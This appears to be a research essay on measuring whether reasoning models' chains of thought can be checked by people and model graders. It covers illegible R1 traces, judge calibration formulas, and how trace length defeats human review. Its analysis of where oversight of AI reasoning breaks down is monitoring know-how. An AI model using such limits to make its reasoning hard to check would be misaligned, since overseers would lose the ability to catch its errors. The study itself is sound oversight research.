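In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025), Jose used GPT-4o to look for traces that barely resemble ordinary language. Fourteen models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, including ten reasoning models, six of which were versions of Claude. GPT-4o graded the traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. In one R1 trace about a chemical reaction, the fluent opening scored 1, a passage containing the phrase "the benz Sibelius" scored 5, and a string of mostly unrelated words scored 8.

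Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but the answers that followed were always legible. Traces became less legible towards the end and on harder questions. Jose also cut off QwQ's traces where the illegibility score first reached 6 and made the model answer, which raised the number of wrong answers by 36%. The cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later, so the result is weak evidence that the illegible text itself was useful.

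The R1 results depended on which company hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) repeated the test with the same code and grader but a different host. Mean illegibility fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. R1's error rate also fell from 40.3% to 28.8%, which suggests that the original host had been running the model badly. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, and added that GPT-4o had inflated some scores for text that was legible but hard to follow.

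GPT-4o was right that much of the original text was gibberish, and human raters would probably have agreed. Better raters would not have revealed that the sample was unrepresentative of R1. The re-run also shows a weakness in Emmons and colleagues' rule of grading only traces that end in a correct answer. Of the 60 original traces that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer, so the rule would have excluded most of the worst text.

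Model raters can also disagree about what is illegible. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes the limits of model graders and similar trouble reproducing such text in open models. In a comment on Jose's work, the same researcher reports inconsistent scores between graders and suspects that they penalise Chinese words even where these make sense. *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial models' estimates of how much of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but not of quirks all three share.

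When a language model grades a trace in chunks, its scores may not show whether a human reader could follow the whole trace. A 30,000-token trace would make about 27 chunks, and a reader could understand each one but lose track of how they fit together.

### Whether the scores carry over to people

The best evidence that traces models can check are also easier for people to check comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who found that training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people to check. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) found that people also gave higher ratings to traces that led different models to the same answer. But its 15 participants rated only four kinds of trace, and two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24. The participants rated clarity and didn't have to use the traces, partly because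 many lacked the medical knowledge. The traces also led models to agree on wrong answers, so a trace that leads different models to the same answer isn't necessarily checkable.

Other projects have compared model labels with human ones. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) used lawyers' labels for 44 legal problems, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used raters' labels for 170 forecasting traces, and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used labels from two of its authors for 100 mathematics traces. Strong models generally agreed well with people, but none of these comparisons tested whether a high score predicts that readers will catch an error.

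Evidence from ordinary prose is mixed. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), model ratings tracked human judgements of readability better than traditional formulas did. But *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that models rated conference abstracts from after 2022 as much more readable than earlier ones, while the formulas scored them as less readable. It attributes the difference partly to a model bias towards the surface fluency that AI writing assistants produce. The same bias could affect model ratings of reasoning traces, which are fluent even when they are wrong.

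Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers with and without the reasoning. These rates, calculated from their published figures, are for factual questions that Qwen3-8B answered:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, answer alone | Right answers rejected, with trace |
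|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

How a model reacts to a trace is evidently a poor guide to how people will react. Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers, and seeing the trace led it to accept most of the wrong ones. Llama3-8B also became more accepting, so the effect isn't only due to a model missing its own errors. Claude became much stricter, but its d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59, so it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' human raters, who judged different questions, accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without the trace.

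A model's misses matter less if they differ from one reading to the next. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps in advanced mathematics solutions, though newer models probably catch more. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which pooled and discussed their findings, outscored Opus 4.6 and two other leading models by up to 12 points on a combined measure of errors caught and sound steps passed. Copies share any systematic blind spots, so many of a single copy's misses must have been closer to oversights. However, a rater that finds more errors isn't necessarily a better substitute for people, because if it catches errors that human readers miss, it will make traces look easier to check than they are.

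### Calibrating a model rater

Researchers can correct a model rater's scores if people have judged some of the same traces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. Applied to legibility, it is:

share people can follow = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all traces that the model rater passes. From the human-rated sample, researchers estimate q₁, the share of followable traces that the model rater passes, and q₀, the share of unfollowable traces that it fails. Suppose q₁ is 90%, q₀ is 70% and the model rater passes 60% of a large collection. The corrected share of followable traces is then 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

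With 100 human-rated traces of each kind, the 95% interval around that 50% is about ±9 percentage points. If people judged 200 randomly drawn traces without the model, the interval would be narrower, at about ±7 points. If q₀ and q₁ were both 95%, the calibrated interval would be about ±3 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true share is near half and the two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% for a calibrated model to give a more precise estimate than human judgements alone.

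The correction also assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same in the sample and the full collection. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption can fail when one calibration is used for two models. On biology questions, a judge's q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same calibration for both models on these questions produced a confident comparison that ranked the wrong model higher.

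A drop in the judge's accuracy is not a reliable sign of failed calibration either. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) found only a weak link between the two across 1,176 transfers between tasks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends testing the calibration on each new set of outputs. If the corrected scores are too high or too low on average, researchers should recalibrate or make no claim about the level of the scores.

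### Short samples and long traces

A calibration done on short traces can fail on long ones. Researchers may still prefer short traces, because just reading 200 traces of 30,000 tokens three times each would take about 950 hours. But people lose track of long traces in ways that a model may not. The model's performance also changes with length. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of agent histories, and this ability declined more than their accuracy on individual steps.

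Suppose the rater from the example, which was calibrated on short traces, still passes 90% of the long traces people can follow but fails only 40% of those they can't, because it can follow many of them itself. If people can follow just 20% of the long traces, the rater will pass 66%. The short-trace correction changes that to 60%, three times the true figure. Adding more short traces to the calibration sample would make this estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

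Researchers therefore need to estimate error rates separately for each range of lengths and spend much of the human reading time on the longest traces. Even a small sample can show that the rater does much worse on long traces. If people couldn't follow 20 long traces and the rater gave only 8 of them a failing grade, the 95% interval for q₀ would run from about 22% to 61%, below the 70% found on short traces. Reading each of those 20 traces three times would take about 95 hours, plus the time spent on long traces that people could follow.

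## What a human-based score measures when traces are too long to read

Few projects can pay for 95 hours of reading to check one range of trace lengths. If raters judge a long trace after reading only part of it, their score depends on both how much they read and how clear the text is.

### The share-read model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the two combine. Suppose a flawed trace contains one error at a random place, and a rater reads a share s of the trace. If that part contains the error, the rater flags the trace with probability h. If it doesn't, the rater still flags the trace at a base rate g, perhaps because a sound step looked odd. Then

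hit rate = s × h + (1 − s) × g

Suppose each rater has ten minutes per trace. At Brysbaert's average speed of about 317 tokens a minute, they can read about 3,170 tokens. In this example, h is 0.9, and g and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound traces that raters accept.

| Trace length | Share read | Hit rate | Balanced accuracy |
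|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 3,000 tokens | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 32% | 35% | 63% |
| 30,000 tokens | 11% | 18% | 54% |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.5% | 12% | 51% |

In all five traces, a rater who reaches the error notices it 90% of the time, so the passages are equally clear. But the score for the 30,000-token trace is close to chance because about nine in ten raters never reach the error.

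Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses a similar ratio for institutions such as patent offices, dividing reviewers' available time by the time needed to review every submission properly. When the ratio falls below one, reviewers skip some submissions or read each less thoroughly, and detect fewer errors. Naito calls this limit an uncalibrated hypothesis, but there is evidence for it from patent examination. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed examiners through promotions that cut their time per application. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. The share-read model predicts a change in the same direction, because a reviewer who reaches fewer faults will approve more flawed work even if their standards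 stay the same.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, people read at normal speed or not at all, but they can also skim and search. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) showed people a multiple-choice question, then gave them 40 seconds with the passage to answer it. The passages averaged 5,159 tokens. The majority of five people was right on half of the questions. At normal speed, they could have read about 4% of the passage. If they knew the answer only when they read the right part and otherwise guessed among the four options, each person would have been right about 28% of the time, and the majority would have been right on about 14% of questions.

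Some of that success may have come from common sense. Searching also works better for answering a question than for checking a trace, because a question supplies words to look for, and a rater looking for an unknown error has no such clue. Skimming was still a poor substitute for reading. On a separate sample of questions, the majority answer of people who could read the whole passage was right 93.5% of the time.

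Other omissions make the model too optimistic. For example, if a value changes between step 5 and step 90, a rater has to read both steps to see the error. If the two steps are at random places, the chance of reading both is s², or about 1% for the 30,000-token trace, and balanced accuracy falls from 54% to 50.4%.

Traces with several independent errors are easier to reject. If a trace has five errors at random places, a rater who reads 11% of it has a 43% chance of reaching at least one, and balanced accuracy rises to about 67%.

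### Clarity per passage and checkability within a budget

The model separates two quantities that a single score can mix together. Clarity per passage is how well raters detect an error in text they have read, which the model represents by h compared with g. Checkability within a budget is how well they judge the whole trace in the time available. A score of 54% could come from a clear 30,000-token trace that raters barely started, or from a 400-token trace that they read in full but found so obscure that they noticed the error only 18% of the time. The long trace needs to be shortened or raters need more time, whereas the obscure trace needs better writing.

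Researchers who know the share read could in principle work back to h:

h = (hit rate − (1 − s) × g) / s

But dividing by a small s magnifies any sampling error. With 100 verdicts on flawed 30,000-token traces, the 95% margin is about ±8 percentage points on the hit rate but about ±72 on h. Estimating h to within 10 points would take roughly 5,200 verdicts, even if g were known exactly. If raters instead read all of a short excerpt containing the error, 35 verdicts would be enough.

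The common ways of coping with long traces each measure one quantity and hide the other:

| Method | What the score measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The same time limit for every trace | Checkability within that limit | Clarity of the passages nobody reached |
| Time in proportion to length | Clarity per passage | The 95 minutes needed for 30,000 tokens |
| Excerpts | Clarity per passage | The search for the right passage, and errors that span passages |
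| Summaries | Checkability with the summary's help | Clarity of the trace itself |
| Short traces only | Clarity per passage | The loss of checkability as traces grow |

A fixed limit, such as the 45 seconds Kirchner and colleagues allowed, therefore measures how well raters can follow and check a trace in that time. If raters instead had time in proportion to a trace's length, the 400-token and 30,000-token traces would both score 90%, provided the raters didn't tire, even though the longer one takes 75 times as long to review.

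There is good evidence that excerpts can work when errors are local. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people check summaries of about 200 words clause by clause against the source text. Using half of the judgements ranked the summaries in much the same order as using all of them (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 is identical order), although scores varied more between annotators. But this score is the average share of accurate clauses, so a 100-step trace scored the same way would get 99% even if its one error made the final answer wrong.

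Excerpts can also change which text people prefer. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators which of two translations was more accurate. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, not a significant difference. On whole news articles, they chose the machine's version 37.0% of the time and the human's 52.0%. Whole articles let them notice inconsistencies, such as a festival whose name changed from one sentence to the next. A reasoning trace can have the same problem when a symbol changes meaning.

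Summaries and other aids can make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when a computer-using agent's steps appeared in a long list broken up by summaries. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

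### Selected problems and few raters

Studies often choose problems that keep the reading manageable. Lim and colleagues required all six formats to reach the right answer, and only 27 of 140 candidate problems qualified. This makes the formats comparable but probably favours easy problems. Roytburg and colleagues used a similar filter. Their models' average traces ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens, so even the longest average would take a person only 18 minutes to read. Leaving out long traces can make a study's score very misleading. If half of a model's traces have 400 tokens and half have 30,000, a study limited to the short ones would report 90% under the ten-minute model, while the average for all traces is 72%.

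Traces also have less to contribute when problems are easy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which AI explanations helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews but helped little with judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations gave people hardly any information they didn't already have. The paper advises researchers to test people without explanations first. Testing raters without traces would likewise show whether a problem leaves them anything to learn.

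Study designers also choose what share of the traces are flawed, which matters because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an earlier visual-search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets are rarer than 1% in cancer screening and airport security. Reading a trace is a different task, but a similar rise in the miss rate would cut h from 0.93 to 0.70.

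Because long traces take a long time to review, studies of them tend to have few raters, and treating each verdict as independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 10 people each judge 20 traces and get 80% of the 200 verdicts right. If the verdicts are all independent, the 95% margin of error is ±5.5 points. But some people are better at the task than others, so verdicts by the same person are correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 widens the margin to ±9.4 points, and having everyone judge the same few traces widens it further.

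Scores also depend on who the raters are. Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank translations. The researchers were more lenient towards machine translations and agreed with each other less (kappa was 0.13, against 0.25 for the professionals), but five people are too few to establish how large the difference usually is. In the share-read model, replacing experts with novices whose h is 0.5 lowers balanced accuracy from 90% to 70% on short traces, but only from 54% to 52% on 30,000-token traces. A study of such long traces could therefore wrongly conclude that expertise hardly matters.

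### Unreliable ratings and weak correlations

Researchers often correlate human ratings with another measure, such as a model rater's scores. Random error in either one pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the correlation each would have with an independent repeat of itself. The expected correlation between human ratings and even a perfect automatic measure is at most the square root of the ratings' reliability.

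*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between its predictions of how safe places look and people's average ratings of images. The estimated ceiling on that correlation was 0.737, and dividing by it gives a corrected correlation of 0.355. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 25 such ratings per image would raise the reliability to 0.8. If ratings of long traces were equally unreliable, reaching 0.8 would also take 25 readings per trace, or about 39 hours for one 30,000-token trace.

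A corrected correlation estimates how strong a relationship would be without measurement error. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) warns against mistaking this estimate for a level that any rater has reached. Its automated scorer's corrected correlation for fluency was 0.83, while a single trained rater's correlation with the consensus of 80 raters was about 0.6. The 0.6 is the right standard for comparing the scorer with a person.

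Partial reading makes verdicts unreliable even when raters are careful. In the share-read model, with half of the traces flawed, two people judging 400-token traces would have a kappa of 0.64. If they read different random parts of 30,000-token traces, kappa would be 0.01. A perfect automatic detector of flawed traces would correlate with one person's verdicts at 0.80 for the short traces and 0.12 for the long ones.

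The correction also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If both raters read the same opening 11% of every long trace, their kappa rises to 0.26, although neither gets more verdicts right. They agree more because they notice the same early errors and miss the same late ones. Researchers who treated this agreement as evidence of reliability would overestimate how much they can learn about the whole trace from the verdicts.

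### Simplified tasks and real decisions

The tasks in a study also affect how much people read. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with questions about the fat content of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time, and its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation and answered the question themselves.

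| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Correct when the AI erred, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

Results from the prediction task wrongly indicated which explanation people would prefer in the decision task, and did not show that people would catch more of the AI's errors with similar plates. Preferences in the decision task did not predict this benefit either, since people favoured the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

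The researchers think the results differed because people must study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can ignore it when making their own decision. In the model, this means the prediction task raises the share of the text that people read. Asking people to think aloud may do the same. When 11 people talked through the decision task, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Asking raters for their reasons helps researchers interpret a verdict, but it may also make raters more careful than they would be at work.

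*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people who can follow a model can still miss its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a simple formula. Some saw how the formula weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw the weights of a two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But when the formula overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected its estimate less than those who didn't.

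Too much information seems to have caused the difference, because the difference almost disappeared when the screen flagged the apartment as unusual. The evidence on large mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, and a price formula is much simpler than a reasoning trace. Still, comprehension questions alone would have made the visible formula look better for oversight than it was.

Simplified tasks are still useful despite these results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues that being able to predict an AI's decisions from its explanations is a minimal requirement. Raters who can't follow a trace when an experiment makes them read it closely are unlikely to do better in a hurry. A good result is less informative, because reviewers at work may not read as closely. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, recommends testing whether a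 proxy measure predicts performance on one specific human task before relying on the measure.

### A ranking that changes with the time limit

A joint score can rank two models differently depending on how long raters have. The joint score here is a model's accuracy multiplied by the raters' balanced accuracy on a set of traces, half of which are flawed. Suppose model A solves 90% of a test with traces of 12,000 tokens, and model B solves 75% with traces of 2,000 tokens. Their passages are equally clear, with the same h, g and false-alarm rate as before.

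| Time per trace | Share of A read | Balanced accuracy, A | Balanced accuracy, B | Joint score, A | Joint score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26% | 61% | 90% | 55% | 68% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 71% | 90% | 64% | 68% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 82% | 90% | 74% | 68% |
| 40 minutes | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 68% |

Model B scores higher until raters have about 24 minutes, when A overtakes it, so a ranking is incomplete unless it states the time limit. The crossing point also depends on the scoring formula. Balanced accuracy gives 50% to a rater who guesses without reading, so a researcher might rescale it to make guessing score zero. A then overtakes B only after about 32 minutes.

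### In defence of budget scores and equal lengths

Some users need to know whether traces can be checked within a fixed time limit. If a company gives its reviewers ten minutes per trace, a balanced accuracy of 54% under that limit means that their approval is weak evidence that a trace is correct, however clearly it is written. This is a good reason to use a fixed limit, provided that nobody presents the score as a measure of the writing.

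Researchers could also fix an accuracy target and report how long raters need to reach it. Under the model, raters need 57 seconds to reach 80% balanced accuracy on a 400-token trace and 71 minutes on a 30,000-token one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar comparison. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but they needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability target.

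Comparisons between models remain fair when their traces are equally long and raters have the same time for each, since neither model gains from brevity. But differences between models become very hard to detect when raters read only a small share of each trace. Suppose h is 0.9 for one model and 0.6 for the other. If raters read everything, the models' balanced accuracies differ by 15 points, and about 90 verdicts per model would usually reveal the difference. If raters have ten minutes for a 30,000-token trace, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and the study needs about 7,000 verdicts per model.

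Matching traces by length can also pair harder problems with easier ones. A concise model may write 10,000 tokens only when a problem is very hard, while a wordy one does so routinely. Comparing their traces on the same problems avoids this, but the traces then differ in length again. Reporting both comparisons would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

### What a study should report

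Papers often omit details readers need to interpret a human evaluation. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries. Although 33 used several annotators per summary, only 12 reported agreement between annotators. Just 12 did any statistical analysis, 9 described their instructions or interface, and 2 released the raw judgements.

The essential figures for reasoning traces are how long the traces were, what share of them the raters read, how much time the raters were allowed and how much they used. A median length is not enough, because raters may fail to check the longest traces. Researchers should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each range of lengths, and state how many traces they excluded for being too long, too hard or wrong. They should also report what proportion of the traces was flawed, how qualified the raters were and whether the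 raters saw summaries or excerpts. Confidence intervals should account for differences between raters and between traces.

The share read is the hardest of these to measure. Software can log which sections appeared on the screen and for how long, but not whether anyone read them. Researchers could plant an error, such as 2 + 2 = 5, at a random place in some traces, making it so blatant that anyone who read the passage would flag it. If raters flag 25% of those traces and 10% of sound ones, they have probably read about a sixth of the text, since (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) is 0.17. Skimmers may spot blatant errors more easily than subtle ones, so this fraction is best treated as an upper estimate of careful reading.

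An interpretable result might read: "Graduate engineers had ten minutes for each trace of about 30,000 tokens and read roughly 11% of it. They flagged 18% of the flawed traces and 10% of the sound ones. When they read 3,000-token excerpts in full, they flagged 90% of those with an error and 10% of those without." A developer could conclude that the passages are clear but reviewers need much shorter traces or much more time.
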